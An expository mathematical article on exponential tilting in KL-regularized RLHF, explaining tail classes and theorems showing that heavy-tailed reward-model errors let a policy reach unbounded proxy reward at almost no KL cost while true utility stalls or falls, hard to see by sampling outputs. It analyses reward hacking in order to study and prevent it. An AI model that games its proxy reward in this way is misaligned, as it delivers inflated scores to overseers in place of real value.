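# Exponential tilting and why exponential tails decide the outcome of KL-regularized optimization

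## What are the base policy, the proxy reward, the KL penalty and a heavy tail?

Exponential tilting means multiplying each probability in a distribution by the exponential of a score, then rescaling so that the total is one. A common way to train language models is to maximize a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the ideal result is the starting model's distribution tilted by the reward. The reward is always somewhat wrong. How much harm this does depends on how often it is wrong by a huge amount, and in particular on whether the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows.

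### Training against a learned reward

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model by sampling outputs and scoring them with the reward model.

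A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this for choosing outputs is called a policy. The base policy, written π0, is the policy before the third step begins. It is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions, whereas people who train language models often use "base model" to mean one fresh from pretraining on web text.

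The reward model is a second network that takes an output and returns a number. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built an early version for text. They showed labelers four continuations of a passage, asked which was best, and trained a model to predict the choice, using 5,000 comparisons for tasks about style and 60,000 for summarization. The labels were rough. Random guessing would give 25% agreement, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarization tasks. The resulting summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labelers liked the copying, and the researchers suspected that some of them were using it as a quick check for accuracy.

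So the number that training pushes up is only a stand-in for what people want. Call the proxy reward U, the true utility V and the error X:

U = V + X

We can write U = V + X for any U and V by defining X as U − V. The equation is informative only with an assumption about X. The simplest assumption is that X is independent of V, so that knowing how good an output is gives no information about how badly the reward model misjudges it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this as their toy model of a noisy reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Real errors are probably not independent of V.

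All three quantities are random variables because they depend on an output sampled from the base policy, π0. "The distribution of X" means the distribution of errors over outputs sampled from π0. The true gain from training is the expected V under the new policy minus the expected V under π0.

The true gain is hard to measure because nobody observes V directly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that optimizing against a reward model improved summaries at first, but that with further optimization the reward became anti-correlated with human preference. To track the gain throughout optimization, Gao and colleagues later replaced human judgments with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold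 score rose, peaked and fell.

One explanation is drift. A reward model learns from outputs that resemble those of the base policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) argues that as training moves the policy away from such outputs, the policy can reach regions where the reward model is less reliable, and optimization then amplifies the reward model's errors.

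### The KL penalty

If drift is the problem, an obvious remedy is to charge for it. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each output y, take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then average over outputs drawn from the new policy:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π0(y)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, a refusal that π0 gives 90% of the time and an answer that it gives 10% of the time, and training moves both to 50%. The log-ratios are ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and their average under the new policy is 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37 nats, and this asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. KL divergence is also infinite whenever the new policy gives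 positive probability to an output that π0 never produces.

The surprisal of an event is minus the natural logarithm of its probability under π0, so an event that happens once in a thousand draws has a surprisal of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. When the base policy is restricted to an event, the KL divergence of the resulting policy from π0 equals the surprisal of that event. For example, if a policy samples from π0 and discards every output outside a one-in-a-thousand class, each remaining output is 1,000 times more likely than under π0. Every log-ratio is therefore about 6.9, and so is the KL divergence, which is their average.

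Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, gives a sense of scale. Gao and colleagues calculate its KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

KL-regularized training maximizes

E[U] − β KL(π‖π0)

where the expectation is under the new policy π. The penalty coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of reward. In the two-reply example with β = 2, the move to 50/50 is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than 1.02.

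Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only the style. Later accounts mostly stress the need to stay where the reward model is valid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, motivates the penalty by the risk that a policy will exploit errors in the reward model.

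An alternative to a KL penalty is a KL budget, a fixed upper limit on the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a budget in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and describe keeping a trained policy within some budget as the consensus recipe against over-optimization. In practice, a penalty can be adjusted to work much like a budget. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β by at most 2% per step to hold the divergence near a target. The difference still matters for the theory, because a penalty allows any amount of divergence if the reward is large enough.

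The evidence on how much the KL penalty helps is mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so adding a penalty had about the same effect on that score as stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL constraint limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. It also cites large training runs for reasoning that succeeded with no KL term, at least one of which used rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model. For RLHF itself, Lambert still describes a KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization, present in most implementations as of 2026.

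In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether controlling the KL divergence during training is enough to achieve high V when the reward is V + X and only the sum is observed. Their theorems sort the cases by the upper tail of X, which describes how quickly large positive errors become rare.

### Tails

Rare errors matter because optimization favors outputs that score highly, whether they are good or the reward model badly overrates them. Training on U alone does not separate the two cases. If enormous overestimates are common enough, producing overrated outputs may be the way to get a high score with the smallest KL penalty.

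The tail function of a random variable U gives the probability P(U > t) that U exceeds a threshold t. It is often easier to work with the tail surprisal, h(t) = −ln P(U > t). By the argument above, h(t) is the KL divergence, in nats, of the policy that samples from π0 but keeps only outputs with reward above t. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, P(U > t) = exp(−t), so h(t) = t. Raising the reward threshold by one unit therefore adds one nat of KL divergence, however high the threshold already is.

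For other distributions, h(t) curves away from that straight line. The table gives h(t), calculated from the standard formulas, for a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, a standard Gaussian, an exponential with mean 1, a Weibull with shape ½, a lognormal whose logarithm is a standard Gaussian, and a Pareto with tail index 2.

| Distribution | P(U > t), for t > 1 | h(10) | h(100) | h(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
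| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Gaussian | roughly exp(−t²/2) | 53.2 | 5,006 | 500,008 |
| Exponential | exp(−t) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | exp(−√t) | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Lognormal | roughly exp(−(ln t)²/2) | 4.5 | 13.1 | 26.7 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 1/t² | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

The tails get heavier going down the rows, as the last column shows. At t = 10, however, the Weibull variable looks the heaviest of the last three and the Pareto variable the lightest. Tail classes describe what happens as t goes to infinity, so moderate thresholds can give the wrong order. This complicates classifying a real reward model from a sample of its scores.

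Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution, no matter how slowly that exponential decays. Formally, for every μ > 0, the product exp(μt) P(U > t) must take arbitrarily large values as t grows. Kwa and colleagues ask for slightly more, that the product tends to infinity, but the two definitions agree on every row of the table. The Weibull, lognormal and Pareto variables are heavy-tailed and the rest are light-tailed. (A Weibull variable has P(U > t) = exp(−t^k) for some shape k. With k = 1 it is the exponential, and it is heavy-tailed only when k is below 1.)

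There is an equivalent definition that connects directly to exponential tilting. The moment-generating function, or MGF, is

M(λ) = E[exp(λU)]

with the expectation under the base policy. It is also the number by which tilting must divide to make the probabilities add up to one. Nair and colleagues prove that a variable is heavy-tailed exactly when M(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, and also exactly when h(t)/t comes arbitrarily close to zero as t grows.

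The Pareto variable in the table has an infinite MGF even for a λ as small as 0.01. Outputs with reward above t contribute at least exp(0.01t)/t² to the expectation. This bound is about 0.02 at t = 1,000, 121 at t = 2,000, and more than a million at t = 3,000. It keeps growing without limit because an exponential eventually outgrows any power of t, so the expectation is infinite. The Gaussian tail shrinks faster than exp(λt) grows, so its M(λ) is finite for every λ. The exponential distribution is a borderline case. With mean 1, it has M(λ) = 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1 and an infinite MGF for λ of 1 or more. It still counts as light-tailed by the definition because its MGF is finite for some positive λ.

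### Names for heavy tails

Some heavy-tailed distributions are more regular than others, and many theorems need the extra regularity. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X₁ > t) → 2 as t → ∞

The limit is 2 because either of the two draws can exceed t alone, and when t is large, almost nothing else contributes to the probability that their sum exceeds t. A large sum is therefore almost always one large term plus an ordinary one. The exponential distribution is far from meeting this condition. For two exponential draws with mean 1, the ratio is exactly 1 + t, which is already 11 at t = 10, because many pairs of moderate values add up to a large total.

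Regularly varying distributions form a narrower class still, with tails that behave like a power of t. They satisfy P(X > t) = L(t) t^(−α) for some α > 0, where L varies so slowly that L(2t)/L(t) tends to 1, as it does for a logarithm. The Pareto distribution is the standard example. According to IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution*, every regularly varying distribution is subexponential and every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed, but neither converse holds. The lognormal and the Weibull with shape below 1 are subexponential but not regularly varying. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but they take some effort to construct and rarely appear in applications.

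Nair and colleagues remark that people from five different communities would probably give five different answers about what "heavy-tailed" means. The most confusing pair of terms differs only by a hyphen. In concentration theory, which bounds how far random quantities stray from their averages, "sub-exponential" usually describes a tail no heavier than an exponential one, which is nearly the opposite of "subexponential" as defined above. A Gaussian variable is only sub-exponential, and a Pareto variable is only subexponential.

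Work on RLHF now draws on both traditions. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify tails by a parameter θ for which P(|X| ≥ t) is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. They call θ = 2 sub-Gaussian and θ = 1 sub-exponential, and reserve "genuinely heavy" for θ below 1. These are upper bounds, so a Gaussian variable also satisfies the condition for θ = ½. Lognormal and Pareto variables do not satisfy it for any θ > 0.

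## Why is the KL-optimal policy an exponential reweighting, and when does it exist?

The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula that can be derived with algebra alone. Suppose training can reach any distribution over outputs. The problem is then to choose the policy π that maximizes E[U] − β KL(π‖π0).

### Deriving the tilt

Both terms of the objective are averages over outputs drawn from π, so they combine into one sum:

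E[U] − β KL(π‖π0) = −β Σ π(y) ln{π(y) / [π0(y) exp(U(y)/β)]}

The right-hand side is almost −β times a KL divergence. The difference is that the weights π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) do not add up to one. Their total is

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(U(y)/β)

which is the MGF of the reward at 1/β. Dividing the weights by Z gives a genuine policy, the exponential tilt of π0:

π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(λU(y)) / Z, where λ = 1/β

Now replace π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) in the sum by Z π_λ(y). The logarithm of Z comes out of the sum, and what remains is a true KL divergence:

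E[U] − β KL(π‖π0) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_λ)

β ln Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative (because ln x ≤ x − 1) and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the maximum of the objective is β ln Z, and only π_λ achieves it. With many prompts, the argument applies to each prompt separately, with its own Z.

The exponential comes from the logarithm in KL divergence. At the optimum, the log-ratio ln[π_λ(y)/π0(y)] equals λU(y) − ln Z, which is linear in the reward, so the ratio itself is exponential in the reward. An output is more likely under π_λ than under π0 if its reward is above β ln Z, and less likely if its reward is below.

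The identity also applies to policies that fall short of the optimum. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that a policy's value is exactly β KL(π‖π_λ) below the best possible value. If a network can represent only some policies, the best of them is therefore the one with the smallest KL divergence to the tilt, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for any restricted class. Real training has a limited network and a limited number of steps, so the tilt is its target, and Dandapanthula and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption that training reaches it.

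Tilting cannot give positive probability to an output that has probability zero under π0, because zero times any finite number is still zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) notes that a training method whose target is a tilt of a frozen policy can only preserve or reweight the kinds of behavior that the frozen policy already has.

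The derivation also assumes that the policy controls everything the tilt reweights. This holds for text generation because, although a language model chooses one token at a time, any distribution over complete outputs corresponds to some rule for choosing the next token. It fails for an agent that calls a tool with a random result. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a minimal counterexample, in which the policy has only one available action and a fair coin then sets the reward to 0 or 1. Every policy has an expected reward of ½ and a KL divergence of zero. Tilting the whole sequence of events would bias the coin toward 1, and with β = 1 the formula β ln Z would give 0.62, which no policy can achieve.

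### Three outputs

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. Under π0 their probabilities are 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 10. With β = 2, the tilt multiplies the probabilities by 1, e^0.5 = 1.65 and e^5 = 148. The products are 0.900, 0.165 and 0.015, which sum to Z = 1.080. Dividing by Z leaves the rare output with about 1.4% of the probability. With β = 1, its multiplier is e^10 = 22,026, Z is 3.374, and the rare output gets about 65%.

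| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 10 | E[U] | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| β = 1.5 | 76.7% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 26.7% | 8.0% | 65.3% | 6.61 | 5.39 |
| β = 0.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 10.00 | 9.21 |

Halving β squares every multiplier, so the rare output goes from negligible to dominant over a small range of β. As β falls, the output with reward 1 first gains probability and then loses it, because the break-even reward β ln Z rises from 0.15 at β = 2 to 1.22 at β = 1.

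We can check the optimum at β = 1 by comparing it with a simpler policy that always produces the rare output. The simpler policy gets a reward of 10 and a KL penalty of ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, so its net value is 0.79. The tilt's net value is 1.22. The difference of 0.43 equals −ln 0.653, the KL divergence from the simpler policy to the tilt, which agrees with the identity.

Suppose the true utilities of the three outputs are 0, 1 and 0, so that the rare output's entire reward is error. Expected V is then the probability of the middle output. It rises from 0.10 to 0.17 at β = 1.5, falls to 0.08 at β = 1, and is almost zero at β = 0.5, while the expected proxy reward climbs to 10. Ordinary checks would probably miss the problem, because a sample of 1,000 outputs from π0 has a 90% chance of not containing the rare output. Dandapanthula and colleagues study the same pattern in a model where bad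 outputs have total probability ε and an automated judge wrongly scores them γ above the good output. The tilt gives the bad outputs at least half of the probability once λγ reaches ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is about 9.2 for ε = 0.0001.

### The variational principle and the history of the tilt

Dividing the optimal value by β gives a formula for the logarithm of the MGF:

ln M(λ) = max over π of {λE[U] − KL(π‖π0)}

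Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this formula using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative, and calls it the Gibbs variational principle. *Information from coincidences* (2026) gives its other common name, the Donsker–Varadhan variational principle. If we know the MGF, we know the best any policy can do, and each policy we try gives a lower bound on the MGF.

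F. Esscher introduced the tilt in 1932 in work on insurance risk, and actuaries still call it the Esscher transform. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938), Cramér used it to estimate the probability that many independent insurance claims add up to an unusually large total. His argument requires the MGF to be finite in some interval around zero, which rules out every heavy-tailed distribution.

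Physicists call the tilt the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The reward corresponds to minus the energy and β to the temperature, so lowering β is like cooling a system toward its lowest-energy states. In economics, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) applies the same formula to a planner who redistributes access to job offers under a KL penalty. Dymetman traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. One of their methods, direct preference optimization, inverts the formula to get the reward from the log-ratio between the trained policy and π0, which avoids fitting a separate reward model.

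### When there is no optimal policy

The derivation above divides by Z, so Z must be finite. Dymetman states this condition and notes that it holds if there are finitely many outputs or if the reward has an upper limit. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also assumes that Z is finite for every prompt.

If Z is infinite, the formula fails and the objective has no upper bound. To see why, we can consider only policies that never produce an output with reward above some cap n. The best of these is the tilt with everything above the cap removed. By the same algebra as before, its value is β ln Z_n, where Z_n includes only the outputs with reward up to n. Each Z_n is finite, but Z_n grows toward Z as the cap rises, so if Z is infinite, β ln Z_n eventually exceeds any number. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space*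 (2007) states the variational formula for any reward bounded on at least one side, even if the MGF is infinite.

A reward with the Pareto distribution of index 2 has a mean of 2 and an infinite MGF at every positive λ. With β = 100 and the reward capped at 1,000, the best achievable value is 2.7, only slightly better than keeping π0. With a cap of 2,000 it is 274, and with a cap of 3,000 it is 1,139. A higher β only raises the cap at which this growth begins.

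For this reward, some policies have infinite expected reward at a finite KL divergence, such as one under which the reward has a Pareto distribution of index 1. The objective is infinite for all such policies, so it cannot rank them, even though some may be useful and others worthless. The result of a real training run with this objective would depend on the training algorithm, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

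When the MGF is finite at some λ but infinite at every larger one, an optimal policy may not exist at that λ. For example, if the reward's density is proportional to exp(−t)/t² for t above 1, then Z is finite at λ = 1, but the tilted density is proportional to 1/t² and has an infinite mean. Policies can get arbitrarily close to the value ln Z, but none attains it. With t³ in place of t², the tilted mean is finite and the tilted policy is optimal.

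### Fixed penalty and fixed budget

With a KL budget of k nats, the problem is to maximize E[U] over all policies with KL(π‖π0) ≤ k. The optimal policy is usually also a tilt, with λ chosen so that KL(π‖π0) = k.

The proof is short. Suppose π_λ has a KL divergence of k, and let π be any other policy within the budget. Since π_λ is optimal when each nat costs β = 1/λ,

E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0) ≤ E_λ[U] − βk

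where E_λ is the expectation under π_λ. The policy π uses at most k nats, so E_π[U] can be no higher than E_λ[U].

To find the right λ, write Λ(λ) = ln M(λ). The derivative Λ′(λ) is the expected reward under the tilt, and the second derivative Λ″(λ) is the variance of the reward under the tilt. Substituting the tilt into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π_λ‖π0) = λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ)

*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) solves the budget problem by setting this expression equal to k. The paper finds the lowest expected profit a portfolio could have if the true distribution lies within k nats of the estimated one. The mathematics is the same with the sign of the reward reversed.

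As λ increases, the KL divergence rises at the rate λΛ″(λ) and the expected reward at the rate Λ″(λ). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 1/λ, or β, which is the marginal gain in expected reward per nat of KL divergence. This makes β the Lagrange multiplier for a limit on the KL divergence, while its reciprocal λ is the marginal number of nats needed per unit of reward. In the three-output example, a limit of 1 nat gives the same policy as a penalty with β ≈ 1.32.

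The correspondence between β and the KL budget can be very uneven. In that example, lowering β from 2 to 1 raises the KL divergence from 0.07 to 5.39 nats. Someone who fixes β without knowing the tail of the reward therefore has little idea how far the policy will move. Fixing the budget instead sets that distance but leaves the corresponding β unknown.

The penalty and budget problems can also differ in whether an optimal policy exists. If the reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, its MGF is infinite for λ ≥ 1, so the penalty problem has no optimal policy when β ≤ 1. The budget problem still has one for every positive budget, because the tilt's KL divergence takes every positive value as λ rises from 0 toward 1. For example, a budget of 5 nats gives an expected reward of 8.09.

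Breuer and Csiszár also work out the exceptions to the usual solution. Translated from losses to rewards, they are as follows.

- If the reward has a maximum and the budget is at least the surprisal of reaching it, the best policy produces only top-scoring outputs. In the three-output example this happens from 9.21 nats upward.
- If the MGF is finite up to some largest value λ_max and the tilt at λ_max has a finite mean, that tilt uses only a finite number of nats. With a larger budget, the highest expected reward is still finite, but no policy attains it. Policies can approach it by spending the remaining nats on tiny chances of enormous rewards, at an exchange rate of 1/λ_max per nat.
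- If the MGF is infinite for every positive λ, the expected reward has no upper limit under any positive budget, however small.

When the proxy reward has heavy tails, replacing the KL penalty with a strict KL budget does not restore a well-defined optimum, because the proxy reward is still unlimited within the budget. Kwa and colleagues prove this for language-model policies. Whether the unlimited proxy reward comes with any gain in true reward is a separate question.

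### Independent errors

To answer that question, we need to know how the tilt treats the two parts of U = V + X. If V and X are independent under π0, the answer is simple, because the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(λU) = exp(λV) exp(λX)

The MGF splits in the same way, into M_V(λ) M_X(λ). Take any set A of values of V and any set B of values of X. Writing 1_A for the variable that is 1 when V lies in A and 0 otherwise, and 1_B likewise for X, the tilted probability that both events happen is

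E[exp(λV) 1_A] / M_V(λ) × E[exp(λX) 1_B] / M_X(λ)

So V and X remain independent after tilting, and each has its own distribution tilted by the same λ. In particular,

E_λ[V] = M_V′(λ) / M_V(λ) = d/dλ ln M_V(λ)

wherever V's MGF is finite around λ. The error does not appear in this formula. As long as M_X(λ) is finite, expected V at a given λ is the same for a tiny error as for a huge one. The true gain is never negative either, since the derivative of E_λ[V] is the variance of V under the tilt.

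The distribution of X can therefore affect the result only by helping determine which values of λ have a finite Z and by using up KL divergence. Because ln M(λ) is the sum of a term for V and a term for X, the total KL divergence is also a sum, and the part from X does not increase true utility.

For example, let V be 0 or 1 and X be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probabilities. At β = 1, expected V rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and the KL divergence is 0.44 nats, 0.11 from V and 0.33 from X. If the error X is +3 or −3 instead, the same penalty β = 1 still gives an expected V of 0.73, but the KL divergence rises to 0.79 nats. Under a fixed budget of 0.44 nats with these larger errors, λ must fall from 1 to about 0.41, and expected V reaches only 0.60.

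Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V is unbounded, expected V under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. The factorization gives a quick proof when both MGFs are finite at every λ. For any level c, ln M_V(λ) is at least λc + ln P(V > c). Its slope, which is expected V under the optimal policy, is at least its value divided by λ. Expected V is therefore at least c + ln P(V > c)/λ, which tends to c as λ grows. Because V is unbounded, this holds for c as large as we like. The theorem needs "light-tailed" to mean that the MGFs are finite at every λ. An exponential error with mean 1 is light-tailed by the usual definition, but no optimal policy exists for it once β is 1 or less, so the limit as β goes to zero is undefined.

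Without independence, the factorization fails, and the error's effect on V can be of either sign. Differentiating the tilted expectation gives the general rule:

d/dλ E_λ[V] = Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(V, X)

where the variance and covariance are those under the tilted policy. More optimization reduces true utility whenever V and X have a negative covariance larger in size than the variance of V. That is what happens in the three-output example with true utilities 0, 1 and 0. The only error belongs to an output with no true utility, and as the tilt raises that output's probability, it takes probability away from the useful one.

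## Why is the exponential tail the dividing line?

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, its MGF is infinite and bounding the KL divergence doesn't limit the expected reward. We can show this without the MGF by building a policy that raises the expected reward with very little KL divergence. The same construction requires a lot of KL divergence when tails are light. When the tail is exponential, the KL divergence needed per unit of expected reward stays constant as the policy targets higher rewards.

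### What a unit of expected reward costs

Suppose we want to raise the expected proxy reward by c. We can pick a high threshold t and give outputs with reward above t a total probability of c/t, keeping the relative probabilities the same among those outputs and among the rest. The outputs above t then contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the expected reward.

Write p for c/t and q for P(U > t), the probability that π0 gives to the same outputs. The ratio of new to old probability is p/q above the threshold and (1 − p)/(1 − q) below it, so the KL divergence has only two terms:

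KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The second term is negative whenever p is larger than q. The first is less than p ln(1/q), because p is less than 1. Since ln(1/q) is the tail surprisal h(t),

KL ≤ (c/t) h(t) = c × h(t)/t

The ratio h(t)/t is therefore an upper limit on the KL divergence needed for the increase, in nats per unit of expected reward. Raising the threshold t makes outputs above it rarer under π0, so each percentage point of probability the policy gives them takes more nats, in proportion to h(t). But these outputs also have higher reward, so the policy needs to produce them less often, in proportion to 1/t. With an exponential tail, h(t) is proportional to t and the two effects cancel. With a heavier tail, h(t)/t tends to zero, so the increase requires almost no KL divergence. With a lighter tail, h(t)/t tends to infinity.

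The table gives the KL divergence of this construction in nats, calculated from the two-term formula with c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability 10/t | Pareto, index 3 | Exponential, mean 1 | Standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 | 5,000,000 |

At t = 10,000, the mean Pareto reward rises from 1.5 to about 16.5 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, because outputs above t have an average reward of 1.5t. No policy with the same KL divergence can raise the mean of the Gaussian reward by more than 0.20 or that of the exponential reward by more than 0.21. Overall spread does not explain the difference, since the Pareto reward has the smallest standard deviation of the three (0.87, against 1 for the others).

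A more familiar way of optimizing is to sample from π0 and keep only the top-scoring thousandth of outputs. For the Pareto reward, that policy has a mean of 15 and a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. The construction at t = 10,000 has a slightly higher mean with less than a three-hundredth of the divergence. It leaves almost all of π0 unchanged, but once in a thousand outputs it produces one of a kind that π0 would produce once in a trillion.

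For the Gaussian reward, by contrast, a high threshold requires far more KL divergence than necessary. Shifting the whole distribution up by 10 takes only 50 nats, a thousandth of what the construction takes at t = 10,000.

The construction also shows why the penalized objective can be unbounded above. With a penalty of β per nat, the construction improves the objective by at least about c[1 − βh(t)/t]. If h(t)/t tends to a constant a and β is below 1/a, this quantity is positive at high thresholds, and we can make it as large as we like by raising c along with t. For a heavy tail, a is zero, so the objective is unbounded at every β.

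### Any expected reward at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues turn the construction into a theorem. Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

To prove it, shift the reward so that its mean under π0 is zero, and choose some c greater than M. The construction moves an amount p − q of probability from below the threshold to above it. The mean therefore rises by p − q times the gap between the average reward above t and the average reward below t. That gap is larger than t, because the upper average exceeds t and the lower average must be negative for the overall mean to be zero. So the new mean is more than

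(c/t − q) × t = c − t P(U > t)

The term t P(U > t) tends to zero for any distribution with a finite mean, so at high enough thresholds the new mean exceeds M.

The KL divergence is at most c × h(t)/t. Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail as one for which exp(at) P(U > t) tends to infinity for every a > 0. Once this product exceeds 1, h(t) is less than at, so the KL divergence is less than ac. Since we can choose a as small as we like, the divergence falls below ε when t is large enough.

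The slightly weaker definition by Nair and colleagues is also enough, because we can choose t from the high thresholds where h(t)/t comes close to zero. Assuming a finite mean is not restrictive, because if π0 has an infinite mean, it already exceeds every target.

The probability above the threshold can fall more slowly than c/t. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose upper tail falls like 1/t³, and give rewards above t a probability of t^(−0.8). The mean then grows at least as fast as t^0.2, while the KL divergence still goes to zero. For the Pareto reward with index 3, a threshold of ten billion adds about 150 to the mean, with a KL divergence of half a millionth of a nat.

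The mean can even be infinite. If the base reward has index 3, a policy that gives it a Pareto distribution of index 1, and so an infinite mean, has a KL divergence of only 0.90 nats from π0. A mixture that follows this policy 1% of the time and π0 otherwise still has an infinite mean, and because KL divergence is convex, its divergence from π0 is at most 0.009 nats. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves a general version of this. If a distribution with a heavier tail than the reference has a finite KL divergence from it, then some distribution with the same kind of tail lies within any positive divergence of the reference, so tightening the limit on KL divergence doesn't rule out that kind of tail.

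Such policies would be hard to recognize from their outputs. In the last row of the table, a person who reads 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of seeing none with a reward above t. The policies would be easier to recognize from recorded rewards, since each output above t scores more than a million, compared with an average of 1.5 under π0.

Theorem 1 does not assume that V and X are independent, and it leaves open what happens to true utility.

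### From reward distributions to tokens

Theorem 1 is about distributions of a single number, but a language model chooses tokens. Kwa and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that a policy choosing one token at a time can reproduce the construction with no extra KL divergence.

The construction begins with complete outputs, multiplying the probability of each by p/q if its reward is above t and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise. The reward then has exactly the distribution used in Theorem 1. The KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions over outputs equals the divergence between their reward distributions plus the average divergence among outputs with the same reward. The second term is zero because outputs with equal rewards are multiplied by the same factor.

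The new policy then chooses each next token with its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far. Multiplying these conditional probabilities along an output gives the output's reweighted probability.

The new rule multiplies π0's probability for each token by the average factor over the completions π0 would write after it, and then rescales. In the Pareto example at t = 10,000, the factor is a billion for extreme outputs and 0.999 for all others. If π0 would reach an extreme output once in a trillion attempts after a given token, the average factor is 1.000, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing. If π0 would reach one once in a million attempts, the average factor is about 1,000. The policy therefore behaves like π0 until the text comes near an extreme output, and then steers strongly toward it.

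Finally, training measures the penalty token by token. Summing the KL divergences between next-token distributions along each output, then averaging over outputs from the new policy, gives the KL divergence between the distributions over complete outputs. The token-level penalty is therefore also below ε. Averaging over tokens instead of summing would make it even smaller.

Theorem 3 assumes that, as in text generation, choosing a token fully determines the next state and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues call this setting a deterministic-transition Markov decision process with Markovian returns. For an agent that receives random tool results, the theorem applies only if the agent's choices can produce the extreme rewards without luck.

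### The limit when tails are light

Kwa and colleagues prove the converse in their Theorem 2. If the reward is light-tailed, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the expected reward, and the expected reward returns to its value under π0 as the divergence goes to zero. They use Lagrange multipliers to show that an exponential tilt reaches a given mean with the smallest KL divergence, then apply a continuity argument. This proof needs some care with exponential tails, because large values of λ give no valid tilt.

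The variational principle gives a shorter proof. For any policy π and any λ > 0,

ln M(λ) ≥ λE_π[U] − KL(π‖π0)

Writing k for the KL divergence and rearranging, we get

E_π[U] ≤ [k + ln M(λ)] / λ

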